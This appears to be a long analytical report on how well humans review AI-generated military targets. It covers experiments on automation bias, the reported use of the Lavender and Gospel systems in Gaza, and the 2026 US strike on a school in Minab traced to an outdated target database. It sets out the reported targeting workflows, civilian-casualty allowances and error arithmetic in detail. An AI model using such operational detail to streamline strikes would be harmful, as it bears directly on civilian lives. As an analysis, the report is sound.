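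The usual example of the opposite error is the USS *Vincennes*, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing all 290 people aboard. Kahn and colleagues treat it as algorithm aversion because the crew overrode a correct output. The Navy found that crew members had misread or misreported the data, which makes this explanation a little less certain. Some of them may never have taken in the correct information, in which case they can't have distrusted it.

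Aversion is the safer mistake only when the machine is proposing an attack, because a reviewer who wrongly rejects a nomination then spares someone. On the *Vincennes*, however, the machine's output was a reason to hold fire. Software that warns of children near a target will likewise save nobody if crews have learned to dismiss it.

### The West Point experiment

Kahn and colleagues tested for both tendencies at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. They invited 529 cadets from a compulsory international relations course, and 236 completed the survey for a very small amount of course credit. The median completion time was 12 minutes.

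Each cadet compared the wing taper, wing tips and tail of an aircraft in a picture with a guide to decide whether it belonged to their own country or to an adversary. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten test rounds with time limits of 10 or 7 seconds. Some of the aircraft's features were partly hidden, and in the five harder rounds one could be completely hidden.

After answering, the cadets usually received advice from a supposed teammate and could keep or change their answer. In the other rounds, they received no advice and their first answer stood. The researchers randomly varied whether the teammate was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had been extensively tested or was still in training, and whether its advice was correct.

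The comparison group consisted of 702 people who had done the same task in 2022 as part of a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries. All of them were 25 or younger and had attended university. The main results cover the easier rounds with AI advice, in which people could check the advice against the picture:

| | West Point cadets | Comparison group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rounds analysed | 516 | 1,592 |
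| Followed wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Rejected correct advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Estimated chance of following the advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The cadets were less than half as likely as the comparison group to abandon a correct answer when the AI was wrong. The estimates in the last row adjust for age, sex, practice scores, and background and trust in AI. Their 95 per cent confidence intervals, 4.4 to 12.1 per cent for the cadets and 15.0 to 21.3 per cent for the comparison group, do not overlap.

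The experiment does not show that the cadets' catch rate was 92 per cent, because it counted people as following wrong advice only if they started with the right answer and then abandoned it. It did not count people who had already made the same mistake as the machine, but in a real review that mistake would pass. The cadets were right in 77 per cent of the practice rounds. If their first answers in the test were equally good, their catch rate would be roughly 70 per cent. On the same assumption, the comparison group, which scored 52 per cent in practice, would have a catch rate of perhaps 35 to 45 per cent. Even these guesses may be too high, since the practice pictures were clearer and had no time limit.

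The figures for rejecting correct advice are harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues say they counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted the first answer, and conclude that both groups were more prone to aversion than to automation bias. But advice that is right or wrong at random should contradict the first answer only half the time, and the number of rounds analysed is about what one would expect for all the easier rounds with AI advice. If the count includes rounds in which the advice agreed with the first answer, many of the "rejections" were people keeping an answer that was already right. The result on automation bias doesn't have this problem, because it counts only people who changed a right answer to a wrong one.

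The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when their adviser was described as well tested as when it was described as still in training. Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made no significant difference. This behaviour is sensible if the description is accurate, but a manufacturer that exaggerated its testing could mislead them.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI may explain the cadets' better results, but say they can't establish this. Their analysis gives the idea limited support, because neither background in AI nor practice scores predicted who would follow wrong advice. The cadets also took the test three years later than the comparison group, after ChatGPT had become widely known. They were student volunteers, and no one would die if they were wrong. A short survey can't reproduce the fatigue of a long shift, and this one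 couldn't test whether people notice a danger that the AI fails to mention.

For the original survey, which *International Studies Quarterly* published in 2024, Horowitz and Kahn questioned about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Britain. They expected people who knew nothing about AI to distrust it, people who knew a little to trust it too much, and people who knew a lot to fall somewhere in between. The probability that someone would change an answer after AI advice was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those with a moderate background and 16 per cent for those with the most.

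That curve fits the prediction, but it combines changes after good advice with changes after bad advice, so the drop from 25 to 16 per cent could mean that knowledgeable people reject bad advice more often or that they ignore good advice more often. The upper end of the curve is also based on few people, as only 25 of the 9,016 respondents got both of the survey's quiz questions about AI completely right.

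### Other military samples

For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of a real AI targeting system and ran two experiments with 2,015 members of the Israeli military. *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from software, especially if the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. More detailed information closed this gap, and the researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

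This is good evidence against the idea that soldiers automatically approve whatever a computer proposes, although Shereshevsky himself stresses that it is a single study with clear limitations. It is weaker evidence about whether reviewers catch errors. A reviewer could approve 80 per cent of the analysts' targets and 70 per cent of the software's without being able to tell correct targets from mistaken ones in either case. Extra detail that leads reviewers to approve more of the software's targets is an improvement only if most of the additional targets are lawful. One reader of Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) wondered whether participants had behaved differently because they were being observed, given reports that some reviewers in Gaza approved targets in 20 seconds.

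In an Australian experiment with officer cadets, neither correct nor wrong AI labels had a significant effect on decisions about whether to shoot. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* describes the experiment, which Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues ran in two rounds in August and September 2024. Each cadet played a remote gunner protecting colleagues, watched 12 clips of a person approaching or walking past, and decided whether to shoot. Some clips had a correct AI label, some a wrong one and some none. The 54 cadets in the first round made the correct decision 78 per cent of the time. The researchers then blurred the footage for 27 others, who were correct 69 per cent of the time. The labels had no significant effect in either round.

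Some cadets could have used the help, even with clear footage. In the researchers' model of that footage, the chance of a correct decision was 94 per cent when the person held a rifle but 32 per cent when they held an oddly shaped camera. Many cadets said they stopped trusting the labels after noticing the first mistake. The samples were too small to rule out a moderate effect, and the 20-second clips gave the cadets time to judge the footage themselves.

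*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges about what shapes their trust in AI for strategic decisions. It is the only one of these studies to sample mid-career and senior officers, but its subject is further from targeting. It measured attitudes, and none of these military studies measured how many wrong targets experienced reviewers catch on a realistic list.

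Civilian research doesn't settle whether people are more likely to rely on AI too much or too little. In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), nine studies found automation bias and four did not, and the evidence for it was much weaker when experts did a task from their own job. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a systematic review that found people under-relied on AI more often than they over-relied on it. Experts can still be misled, though. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* describes a study in which radiologists' accuracy in reading mammograms fell from about 80 per cent to between 20 and 45 per cent when a supposed AI gave them wrong suggestions. More experienced radiologists were also affected, but less so.

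### Whether people and AI do better together

Even a good reviewer might make the combined result worse if the machine is better than the reviewer. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments and measured differences in standard deviations, using Hedges' g. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23. The combination did better than the person alone when the person was better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

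Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (October 2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the data. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 across 1,955 results from 420 papers. In the 171 results that also measured the AI alone, the combination did worse than the better of the two by 0.35. Newer models have therefore not removed the problem, although results varied widely between experiments.

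Most such experiments score overall performance, but in targeting one kind of error can be much worse than the other. These findings therefore do not establish that armed forces should drop human review once software outperforms analysts. The machine alone is right about 900 of the 1,000 targets on the original list. A reviewer with a catch rate of 50 per cent and a false rejection rate of 10 per cent would stop 50 of the 100 wrong targets and keep 810 of the 900 lawful ones, for a total of 860 correct decisions. Accuracy would fall from 90 to 86 per cent, so the review would count as a loss in an experiment that scored overall performance.

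But the review has also prevented 50 wrong strikes, while blocking 90 lawful ones. If a wrong strike does nine times as much harm as a correct one does good, as in the earlier examples, the review has a net benefit of 450B − 90B, or 360B. The meta-analyses are a reason to measure c and r separately, but they don't by themselves show that reviewing targets is useless.

*AutoAnalysis* also found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task, but presents this as a hypothesis for further experiments because the studies differed in other ways too. In targeting, this division of work would mean that software matches the building to its coordinates while an analyst establishes who uses it now, instead of repeating the software's work.

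### Remedies for weak review

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarizes research finding that people rely less on a machine's answer when asked to decide before seeing it, which reduces over-reliance. All the cadets in the West Point experiment decided first. This may be one reason so few followed wrong advice, but the experiment had no group that saw the advice first for comparison. Deciding first can also make people cling to a wrong first impression. It would not have helped on the *Vincennes*, where the crew had a view of their own and needed to give it up.

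Even if the machine's label is hidden, an analyst who receives a building for review knows that the machine nominated it as a target. To get an independent judgement, staff would have to mix in comparable buildings that the machine had not nominated, which would take more of the analysts' time.

In a real campaign, nobody knows c, the share of wrong targets that reviewers catch, because the ones they miss often go undiscovered. Staff could estimate it by planting known errors in the review queue and counting how many the reviewers catch. About 100 planted errors would give c to within 10 percentage points. The errors would have to resemble real mistakes, since a reviewer who catches every wrong grid reference may still miss outdated records. The system would also have to block any strike order for a planted target.

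Beck and colleagues show that this works as a measurement, but it looks less promising as a way of making people more careful. Half of their participants saw three wrong AI figures at the start and half saw three correct ones, and the two groups then caught errors at about the same rate.

Researchers have tested showing reviewers sources and uncertainty more than they have tested the other remedies, with mixed results. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports the most encouraging result. People checked legal claims for defects using software that cited the relevant documents. In one major category of error, they correctly rejected 9 percentage points more of the invalid cases (a higher c) and correctly accepted 9 points more of the valid ones (a lower r), though the study contained few defective cases.

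Giving reviewers more explanation may not help them, and can make their judgement worse. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), analyses written by a language model did not significantly change how accurately people predicted incomes or reoffending, or how much they relied on the AI. *Trusting the Tool* notes that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easier than doing the task alone. Displaying the machine's confidence has also had mixed results, according to *The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2025). For targeting, these findings favour showing analysts a dated image they can check in seconds over a paragraph of fluent reasoning.

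**Workload limits.** None of these experiments tested a cap on the number of targets per reviewer, so the case for one is mostly indirect. Longer reviews catch more errors, and CIGI's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* argues that human judgement may become procedural when recommendations arrive faster than people can question them. A cap would be easier to justify if a force used planted errors to find the pace at which reviewers start to miss more of them.

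Rewards may also help. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) found that paying people for independent judgement reduced over-reliance and improved results if the payment adjusted to the situation, while fixed payments led people to game the scheme. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, a bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants had no meaningful effect. A commander who praises analysts for the number of targets they clear gives them an incentive against independent judgement.

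Suppose two reviewers check every target and either can stop it. Each catches 50 per cent of the wrong targets and rejects 5 per cent of the lawful ones. If their mistakes are unrelated, together they catch 75 per cent of the wrong targets and reject just under 10 per cent of the lawful ones, so the share of wrong targets left in the original list falls to 3 per cent. If they always make the same mistakes, it stays at 5.5 per cent, as with one reviewer.

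Two real reviewers' mistakes would partly overlap. In the example of the outdated database, where one reviewer caught 35 of 100 wrong targets, a second with the same file and skills would raise the total to about 44. If their mistakes were unrelated, the total would be 58.

Medical research supports the emphasis on different mistakes. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses in which groups combining people and AI were more accurate than either alone because their errors differed and tended to cancel out. None of the published experiments cited here tests a second reviewer on military targets. The arithmetic suggests that the second reviewer should work from different evidence, such as a fresh image or a local source, and should not know the first's decision.

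## The Gaza target lists and the difference between approval and review

No experiment has followed reviewers through a real campaign. The nearest substitute is testimony from the war in Gaza, where the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) used two programs, the Gospel and Lavender, to help find targets after Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023. Some Israeli intelligence officers say they barely checked Lavender's targets, and one says he spent about 20 seconds on each. The IDF says its analysts independently examine every target. In both accounts a person approves each strike, but the accounts differ on whether anyone looked at the evidence first.

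### What the two systems produced

The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, proposes objects, mainly buildings. According to the IDF (2024), it merges separate datasets and suggests which objects an analyst should investigate for links to an armed group. The IDF first used it in an operation in 2021. Aviv Kochavi, the chief of staff at the time, later said this "machine" had produced 100 new targets a day, whereas the army had sometimes created only 50 a year in Gaza. *A mass assassination factory*, a +972 Magazine investigation from November 2023, quotes him and a former intelligence officer, who said that a person would look over each target but "need not spend a lot of time" on it.

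The Lavender system deals with people. In *Lavender* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and the Hebrew outlet Local Call, six unnamed intelligence officers described how it worked. Engineers trained it on data about known members of the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It then searched surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million people for similar patterns, and gave almost everyone a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant.

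Three people familiar with the systems later gave the Washington Post a similar account of the scoring. Being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant or frequently changing address or phone number could raise a person's score. The Jerusalem Post's summary of their account adds that estimates from the various algorithms fed into the Gospel, which analysts could query. The two systems were therefore less separate than the first reports suggested, and a man's score could help make his house a target.

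### From a score to permission to strike

In earlier wars, an officer who wanted to add someone to the target list had to gather evidence that the person was a senior militant, find his home and establish when he was there. The case then went to a legal adviser for approval, according to The Guardian's *The machine did it coldly* (2024). After 7 October the army decided to treat every member of Hamas's military wing as a target, whatever his rank. It did not know who most of the junior members were, because it had not routinely tracked them.

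About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred of Lavender's names by hand, and found that about 90 per cent really were affiliated with Hamas. By the officers' account, the army then gave sweeping approval to adopt the program's lists. Officers no longer had to find out why Lavender had picked a man or look at the raw intelligence about him. Four of the six said that the list reached as many as 37,000 names. For a suspected junior militant, the process now ran roughly as follows:

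1. Lavender gave him a score above the current cut-off.
2. An officer checked that he was male.
3. Tracking software, including a program called "Where's Daddy?", sent an alert when he entered his home.
4. Staff compared the expected civilian deaths with a fixed allowance. In the early weeks this was 15 or 20 for each junior militant, though it later fell to five for a time.
5. The air force bombed the house, usually with an unguided bomb.

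Only the first step dealt with whether the man was a fighter. The officers explained the second step by saying neither military wing has women, so a woman on the list had to be a mistake. An officer whom Abraham calls B. said he spent 20 seconds on each name at this stage, checked dozens a day, and added no value "apart from being a stamp of approval". Only he gave the 20-second figure, although other officers also described the check as minimal.

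B. said that on days without enough targets they lowered the cut-off for attacks, and that superiors shouted at them for more targets. When the army defined a Hamas operative more broadly, Lavender began to flag police officers and civil defence workers. Another source, who had worked with the team that trained the program, said that its training data had included civil defence workers from the start. If so, Lavender had learned to treat some ordinary civilian communication patterns as signs of a militant.

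### The Israeli reply and the later evidence

The IDF told the Guardian in April 2024 that it doesn't use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack. In a longer explanation that June, it said that an analyst must examine the basis for any suggestion, a second intelligence officer must approve the target, and an operational commander must decide on the strike. It also said that inclusion in the database can't be the sole reason for attacking someone, and that staff must assess the expected civilian harm for each strike instead of by category. The IDF updated the explanation in October 2026 and still calls the press claims "completely false".

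Much of this reply describes what the IDF's orders require, while the officers describe what they did. Both accounts could be true if some units had ignored their orders, but the officers say the army itself authorised the shortcut, so one side must be wrong on that point.

The "database" defence is the weakest part of the reply. As UPI (2024) pointed out, Israel claims the right to attack any member of Hamas, so a database of suspected members is in effect a list of potential targets. Unit 8200 is the intelligence unit that developed Lavender. In a 2023 lecture that Abraham obtained, the head of its data science centre described a system that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. He said his staff ranked the results and set a threshold, and he stressed that people make the final decisions. Even so, ranking people this way is hard to distinguish from predicting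 who is a militant.

The Guardian's article used the same six officers, so it doesn't independently confirm the press account. *Israel's Targeting AI*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, urges caution about the systems' alleged capabilities and their role because so little information is available.

More testimony appeared in 2026 in *NAZA*, a documentary by Abraham and Rachel Szor named after the army's Hebrew acronym for collateral damage. It draws on 24 anonymous military and intelligence personnel, according to Tech Times UK's *New Venice Documentary 'NAZA' Exposes Israel's Targeting Systems in Gaza* (2026). The Guardian released it online on 7 December, and the IDF disputed its allegations, according to i24NEWS's *IDF disputes allegations in documentary NAZA as it becomes available to watch* (2026). Having 24 witnesses makes the original story harder to dismiss as the complaint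 of a few disgruntled officers. However, Abraham worked on both projects, and some of the original six may be among the 24. Records of how often analysts opened the underlying intelligence, and how often they rejected a name, would be much better evidence, but the IDF does not seem to have released any.

### Software or orders

If the officers are right, their commanders were responsible for the cursory reviews. The army had used a system of this kind since 2021, and Lavender had been only an auxiliary tool until the approval two weeks into the war. The rules weren't the only change, since Unit 8200 also adjusted the algorithm in those weeks, but a better algorithm would not have prevented officers from opening a file.

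The demand for targets also came before the army had approved enough of them. *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (Ben Daniel, 2026) repeats an account from the newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth of a cabinet discussion about 48 hours into the war. Told that the air force had struck 1,500 targets, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it had not struck 5,000. The chief of staff answered that the army did not have 5,000 approved targets.

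The pace of strikes in the first two weeks can't have been due to Lavender, because its lists did not yet have blanket approval. The IDF said it hit 2,687 targets in the first five days, and classed half of them as "power targets", such as high-rises and public buildings. Intelligence sources told +972 Magazine that the IDF struck these largely to make civilians put pressure on Hamas. By 10 November the total was 15,000, or about 430 a day, compared with 100 to 120 a day in the 2014 war.

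The software probably helped the army keep up that pace. Two people familiar with the operation told the Washington Post, according to the NZ Herald's version of the story, that the Gospel had refilled the army's bank of targets quickly enough for the campaign to continue without interruption. Ben Daniel argues that AI gave the government the means to carry out its intent. IEMed (2025), a yearbook on Mediterranean affairs, similarly concludes that the IDF used AI to expand and speed up its targeting rather than refine it. The IDF told the Post, in a statement reported by Ynetnews, that the tools had made its process more accurate and, if anything, reduced collateral damage. Even if that is true of the average strike, a large increase in the number of strikes can still increase the total harm.

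A rough calculation suggests that the army could have examined far more names than the officers say it did. At half an hour per name, 37,000 names would take 18,500 hours. The army's targeting directorate has hundreds of officers and soldiers, and 300 of them working twelve-hour shifts could have finished in just over five days. Many of these staff had other jobs, and half an hour may be too little to establish whether a man belongs to an armed group. At four hours per name, the same team would have needed about six weeks to examine the whole list, but it had to examine only the men the army was about to attack.

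### What the reported figures imply

If 10 per cent of 37,000 names were wrong, the list contained 3,700 people who should not have been on it. The IDF denies that such a list existed, and each figure is uncertain even if the officers' account is accurate. The table shows how the total changes under different assumptions.

| Assumption | Wrong names out of 37,000 |
| --- | --- |
| The reported 10% error share | 3,700 (10%) |
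| The same share, with the margin of error for a sample of 300 | 2,400 to 5,000 (7–13%) |
| 10% of the first 25,000 names are wrong, and 30% of 12,000 added at a lower cut-off | 6,100 (16%) |
| Gaza had 28,000 fighters, and Lavender found all of them | 9,000 (24%) |

The last row matters because 90 per cent of 37,000 is 33,300, which is more than the Guardian's pre-war estimate of 25,000 to 30,000 fighters in Hamas's military wing. Islamic Jihad had perhaps a few thousand more. Other estimates for Hamas go up to 40,000, which would make the 10 per cent figure possible. If the lower estimates are right, either the peak list was much less accurate than the sample, or the staff who checked the sample counted people outside the military wings as correct.

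The second explanation is plausible because the officers were vague about what counted as an error. Abraham writes that the sample measured "affiliation with Hamas", but B. took the result to mean that 10 per cent of the targets were not in the military wing. Hamas governed Gaza, so a civil defence worker on its payroll could count as a correct identification under Abraham's definition but an error under B.'s. One source asked whether someone who helped Hamas without a salary, or who had left years ago, should count as an operative. Lavender also picked out militants' relatives, men who shared a name and nickname with an operative, and people using a phone that had once belonged to one.

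The sample also seems to have tested only whether the named person was affiliated with Hamas, not whether he was carrying the phone the army tracked. B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes arose when a target had given his phone to a son, an older brother or someone else, whom the army then bombed at home with his family. If 90 per cent of the names were right and the tracking led to the right man 90 per cent of the time, only 81 per cent of the strikes would be aimed at an actual fighter.

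Nobody outside the army knows how many of the 37,000 people on the list it attacked. It can't have attacked them all by 10 November, because it had struck only 15,000 targets of every kind by then. B. spoke of "thousands". If the army attacked 5,000 men and 10 per cent were wrong, it misidentified 500. If each of the 5,000 strikes also killed only two bystanders, 10,000 civilians would have died, and perfect identification would have saved few of them. The allowance of 15 or 20 civilians per militant, and the practice of attacking men at home, probably affected the death toll more than Lavender's error rate did.

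### Whether checking one attribute is verification

Michael Schmitt, a law professor at West Point, defends the tools in the Lieber Institute's *The Gospel, Lavender, and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2024). He argues that neither tool is unlawful in itself. Both can help an analyst find relevant intelligence they would otherwise miss, and failing to use them might sometimes breach the duty to take feasible precautions. He thinks critics have taken the 20 seconds out of context, since reviewing Lavender's output is only one step in a longer process. The time needed also depends on the target, since an analyst can verify a rocket launcher very quickly, but verifying a person who isn't fighting at that moment takes far more effort.

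Schmitt says he has no first-hand knowledge of how the IDF uses the systems, and his description of them largely follows the IDF's. He describes as "especially troubling" the reports that analysts accept the output without further assessment. He and his critics therefore disagree less about the law than about what happened. Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, who also defend the process, say operational, legal and intelligence authorities each examine a target after the software suggests it. If one of them rechecked whether the man was a fighter, an earlier 20-second check would do little harm. According to the officers, nobody did, because the later steps dealt only with his location, the bystanders and the choice of bomb.

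The Lieber Institute's *AI-Based Targeting in Gaza* (2024), Klaudia Klonowska's survey of expert opinion, sets out the critics' case. Marta Bo and Jessica Dorsey argue that attackers, with or without AI, can't take the required precautions if they have no time to look closely at a target. Christopher Elliott finds it implausible that people could make sound, dispassionate legal judgements at that speed amid national trauma and fury. B. drew the opposite conclusion from the same trauma, trusting a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Soldiers' grief is a fair reason to want a machine's opinion as well, but a grieving officer who approves a name in 20 seconds isn't checking the machine's work.

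*Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, a 2026 interview with Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak on the German site netzpolitik.org, presents an analysis concluding that Lavender itself violates the law of war. That claim is harder to defend than the criticism of how officers used Lavender, because an analyst could lawfully use the same scores to decide which files to open first. But the reported training data is a real design fault, and checking that a target is male does not correct it.

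Checking that a target was male did not usefully verify that he belonged to an armed group, since about half of Gaza's civilians are male. The check could remove only women, so it caught no civilian men. If half of the wrong names had been women, it would have cut a 10 per cent error share to about 5 per cent. But the Guardian describes the 37,000 as men, in which case the check would have had almost no errors to remove. B. mentioned telling male voices from female ones, so officers may have been listening to the target's phone. That would reveal that he had given it to his wife, but not that he had given it to his brother.

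A better defence is that the army had verified the method instead of the men. One source said that even if you don't know the machine is right about a particular person, "you know that statistically it's fine". This isn't absurd, because the law arguably lets a machine do part of the verification, and every method of identification has an error rate. But the duty to verify applies to each target and requires whatever further checks are feasible, and staff had time to look at the intelligence on at least some of these men. The statistics also covered only one sample, and the army reportedly lowered the cut-off afterwards. Klonowska points out that deciding whether 90 per cent is accurate enough is a crucial legal choice, even though it looks like a technical one.

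Another officer defended the policy by saying that verifying a senior commander was worth an analyst's time but verifying a junior militant was not, so the army had to accept the machine's margin of error. This is a poor reason to attack the men analysts didn't check, though it may be a sensible way to ration analysts' time. By the threshold formula, an attacker must be more certain of a target when a correct strike would achieve less. If the threshold for an ordinary fighter is 90 per cent, it is about 98 per cent for a man whose death would achieve a fifth as much.

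## The Minab school strike and checks against outdated records

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, US missiles hit a primary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran, and more than 150 people died. American staff had reportedly reviewed the building several times and kept it on their target list each time, whereas the dispute in Gaza is over whether officers looked at the evidence for targeting a named person.

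The staff seem to have checked the target against its record without confirming the building's current use. In a record check, an analyst confirms that the target matches its file, with the right coordinates, complete paperwork, and a listed function that makes the building a lawful target. This check can't catch mistakes already in the record. To catch those, someone has to look at the building again, in a recent image or through a source nearby, and establish what it is now.

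### From naval base to school

The building had once belonged to the neighbouring base of the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces. More than a decade before the strike, the Iranians fenced it off and turned it into the Shajareh Tayyebeh school, according to Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026). Some pupils were the children of Guard officers and others came from local families. The change was visible from above. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) describes walls between the school and the base, separate entrances, and a playground and sports markings that appeared years before the attack.

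The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation, says an American intelligence analyst noticed the change in 2019 and recorded it in a digital tool that had no link to the official target database. That database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s, still depends heavily on people typing in updates, and has never been connected to at least two other intelligence databases. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which runs MIDB, is years behind schedule in moving to an automated replacement called MARS. *Defense Intelligence*, an audit by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), had already catalogued technical and operational risks to the MARS programme.

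Staff reviewed the site several more times after 2019, but nobody updated the database. A US official told the Associated Press that the people who developed targets did not know the building was a school.

Repeated reviews add nothing if every reviewer reads the same database entry. Suppose 2 per cent of entries describe buildings that have since become civilian. Five reviewers who each compare a target with its entry will all pass it, and the chance of a mistake will still be 2 per cent. Suppose instead that a single analyst looks at a recent image, notices 80 per cent of such changes and wrongly doubts 5 per cent of the unchanged buildings. About 0.4 per cent of the buildings this analyst passes will be civilian.

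### The strike and the number of dead

Bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40 that morning, and the school's staff called parents to pick up their children. State media announced at 10:15 that schools across the country would close. The provincial governor put the Minab strike at around 10:45, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), but a father said he reached the school at about 11:20 and was waiting outside when the missile hit.

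The attack damaged at least five buildings in the compound. Within days, NPR's *Satellite images show Iran school strike hit more buildings than earlier reported* (2026) used commercial images to argue that the school was part of a precision strike on the military complex, possibly based on outdated targeting information. If so, someone had chosen the building as a target, and the missiles hit it as intended.

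Counts of the dead differ. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) gives the Minab prosecutor's final figure as 156: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and an unborn child. Seventy-three of the pupils were boys, although many reports call the school a girls' school. Airwars named 157 of the dead, including 123 children, and estimated a total of between 157 and 168. Its minimum was still 157 in October (Airwars, 2026).

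The number 168 comes from Iranian state media, and outlets disagree about whether it includes adults. The Associated Press gives it as the total number of deaths, while Cohen's CNN report, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, gives 168 children and 14 adults. Some outlets probably mistook a total for a count of children. The best evidence is the list of names, which indicates about 157 deaths, roughly 120 of them children.

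### What is known about the cause

The United States has not formally accepted responsibility. President Trump at first blamed Iran, and said in late June, "I don't think it was us," although The New York Times (2026) had already reported on 11 March that military investigators had determined that a US Tomahawk missile hit the school, and that outdated targeting data might be the reason. The military then opened a formal investigation that would interview everyone from planners to the people who carried out the strike, according to NPR's reporting, carried by Michigan Public (2026). Admiral Cooper, the head of Central Command, has said only that the attack "correlated" with US strikes on a Guard base. In September, a UN fact-finding mission concluded that the school had been "clearly identifiable". The State Department dismissed the mission's report as not credible.

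Much less is certain about how the mistake went uncorrected until the day of the strike, because nearly all the accounts come from unnamed officials. CNN published the most damaging account on 7 July. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), three sources told CNN of repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence on targets in Iran. Senior commanders reportedly bypassed these warnings and approved the strikes anyway. Two of the sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets for the start of the war, and that the decision contributed directly to the strike on the school.

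The reported warnings were about the age of the intelligence and didn't identify the building as a school. Most buildings in an old file probably haven't changed, but if 1 per cent of military buildings pass into civilian use each year, about 7 per cent of entries will be wrong after seven years, the reported age of the imagery used for Minab. If, as in earlier examples, a correct strike has a benefit of B and a wrong one does harm of 9B, attacking a building listed in a seven-year-old entry has an expected value of about 0.3B without a check, and 0.93B after a check that would reveal any change. For a building that might hold a hundred children, 9B is far too low. If the harm is 99B, the unchecked attack has an expected value of about −6B.

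The need to act quickly is also a poor excuse for this kind of target. A delay might have let boats or crews leave the base, but the building would still have been there the next day. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued in March that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. That argument is much stronger if commanders had been warned that the intelligence was old.

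CNN also reported that the military had skipped part of its normal review after the strike. Analysts completed the two quick stages of damage assessment within a week, and these indicated that the United States was responsible. By early July, nobody had ordered the third and last stage, in which analysts, usually from the DIA, review all the imagery and other intelligence on the site. A US official told Cohen that the Pentagon intended its separate investigation to replace this stage, and wanted that investigation to be independent of the agencies involved in the strike. This is reasonable, since the DIA runs the database that contained the wrong entry, but it doesn't explain why Central Command let only a handful of officers see the investigators' interviews while US forces were still attacking targets in Iran and could have learned from the interviews.

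Members of Congress have had to work from the same press reports. In a letter released by Senator Schiff's office (2026), 25 Democratic senators asked on 13 July for the full investigation, an unclassified version and a plan to prevent similar mistakes. They noted that the government had spent weeks planning the war. On 24 July, Senator Tim Kaine (2026), who had signed that letter, asked what formal procedure analysts have for reporting a concern about a target, and how anyone reviews the target afterwards. These questions address the central problem in the 2019 failure, because an analyst checked current conditions and noticed the change, but nobody with authority over the record had to respond.

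In September, Bloomberg reported the internal inquiry's findings, again citing officials familiar with it. According to Chennamkulath's account of the Bloomberg report, investigators identified outdated intelligence, misclassification of the site, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI.

Critics also blame cuts to civilian protection staff. Wes Bryant, who led assessments of civilian harm at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, told the Associated Press that the cuts had stopped its work on updating no-strike lists. He added that the list was well known to be out of date when he worked there. The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026) describes an unreleased Pentagon report on the centre, which had lost most of its employees, abandoned a database of records and begun building an AI assistant. The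 cuts may have removed people who would have caught the mistake, but they can't explain how it arose, because the entry had been wrong for years before Hegseth took office. The centre had also not caught it before the cuts.

The investigators submitted their report to Central Command in April. In October, Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to withhold it until after the midterm elections on 3 November, according to Crust News and Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026). The Pentagon does not appear to have published it since.

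| Claim | Main evidence | How firm it is |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The building had visibly been a school for years | Satellite images and the UN mission | Established |
| US missiles hit it | Footage of a Tomahawk, Cooper's statement and preliminary US findings | Established, though not formally admitted |
| The target database still listed it as military | Unnamed officials, speaking to several outlets | Very likely, and consistent with the precise hits |
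| An analyst recorded the change in 2019 | Unnamed officials, in the Los Angeles Times and Associated Press reports | Likely |
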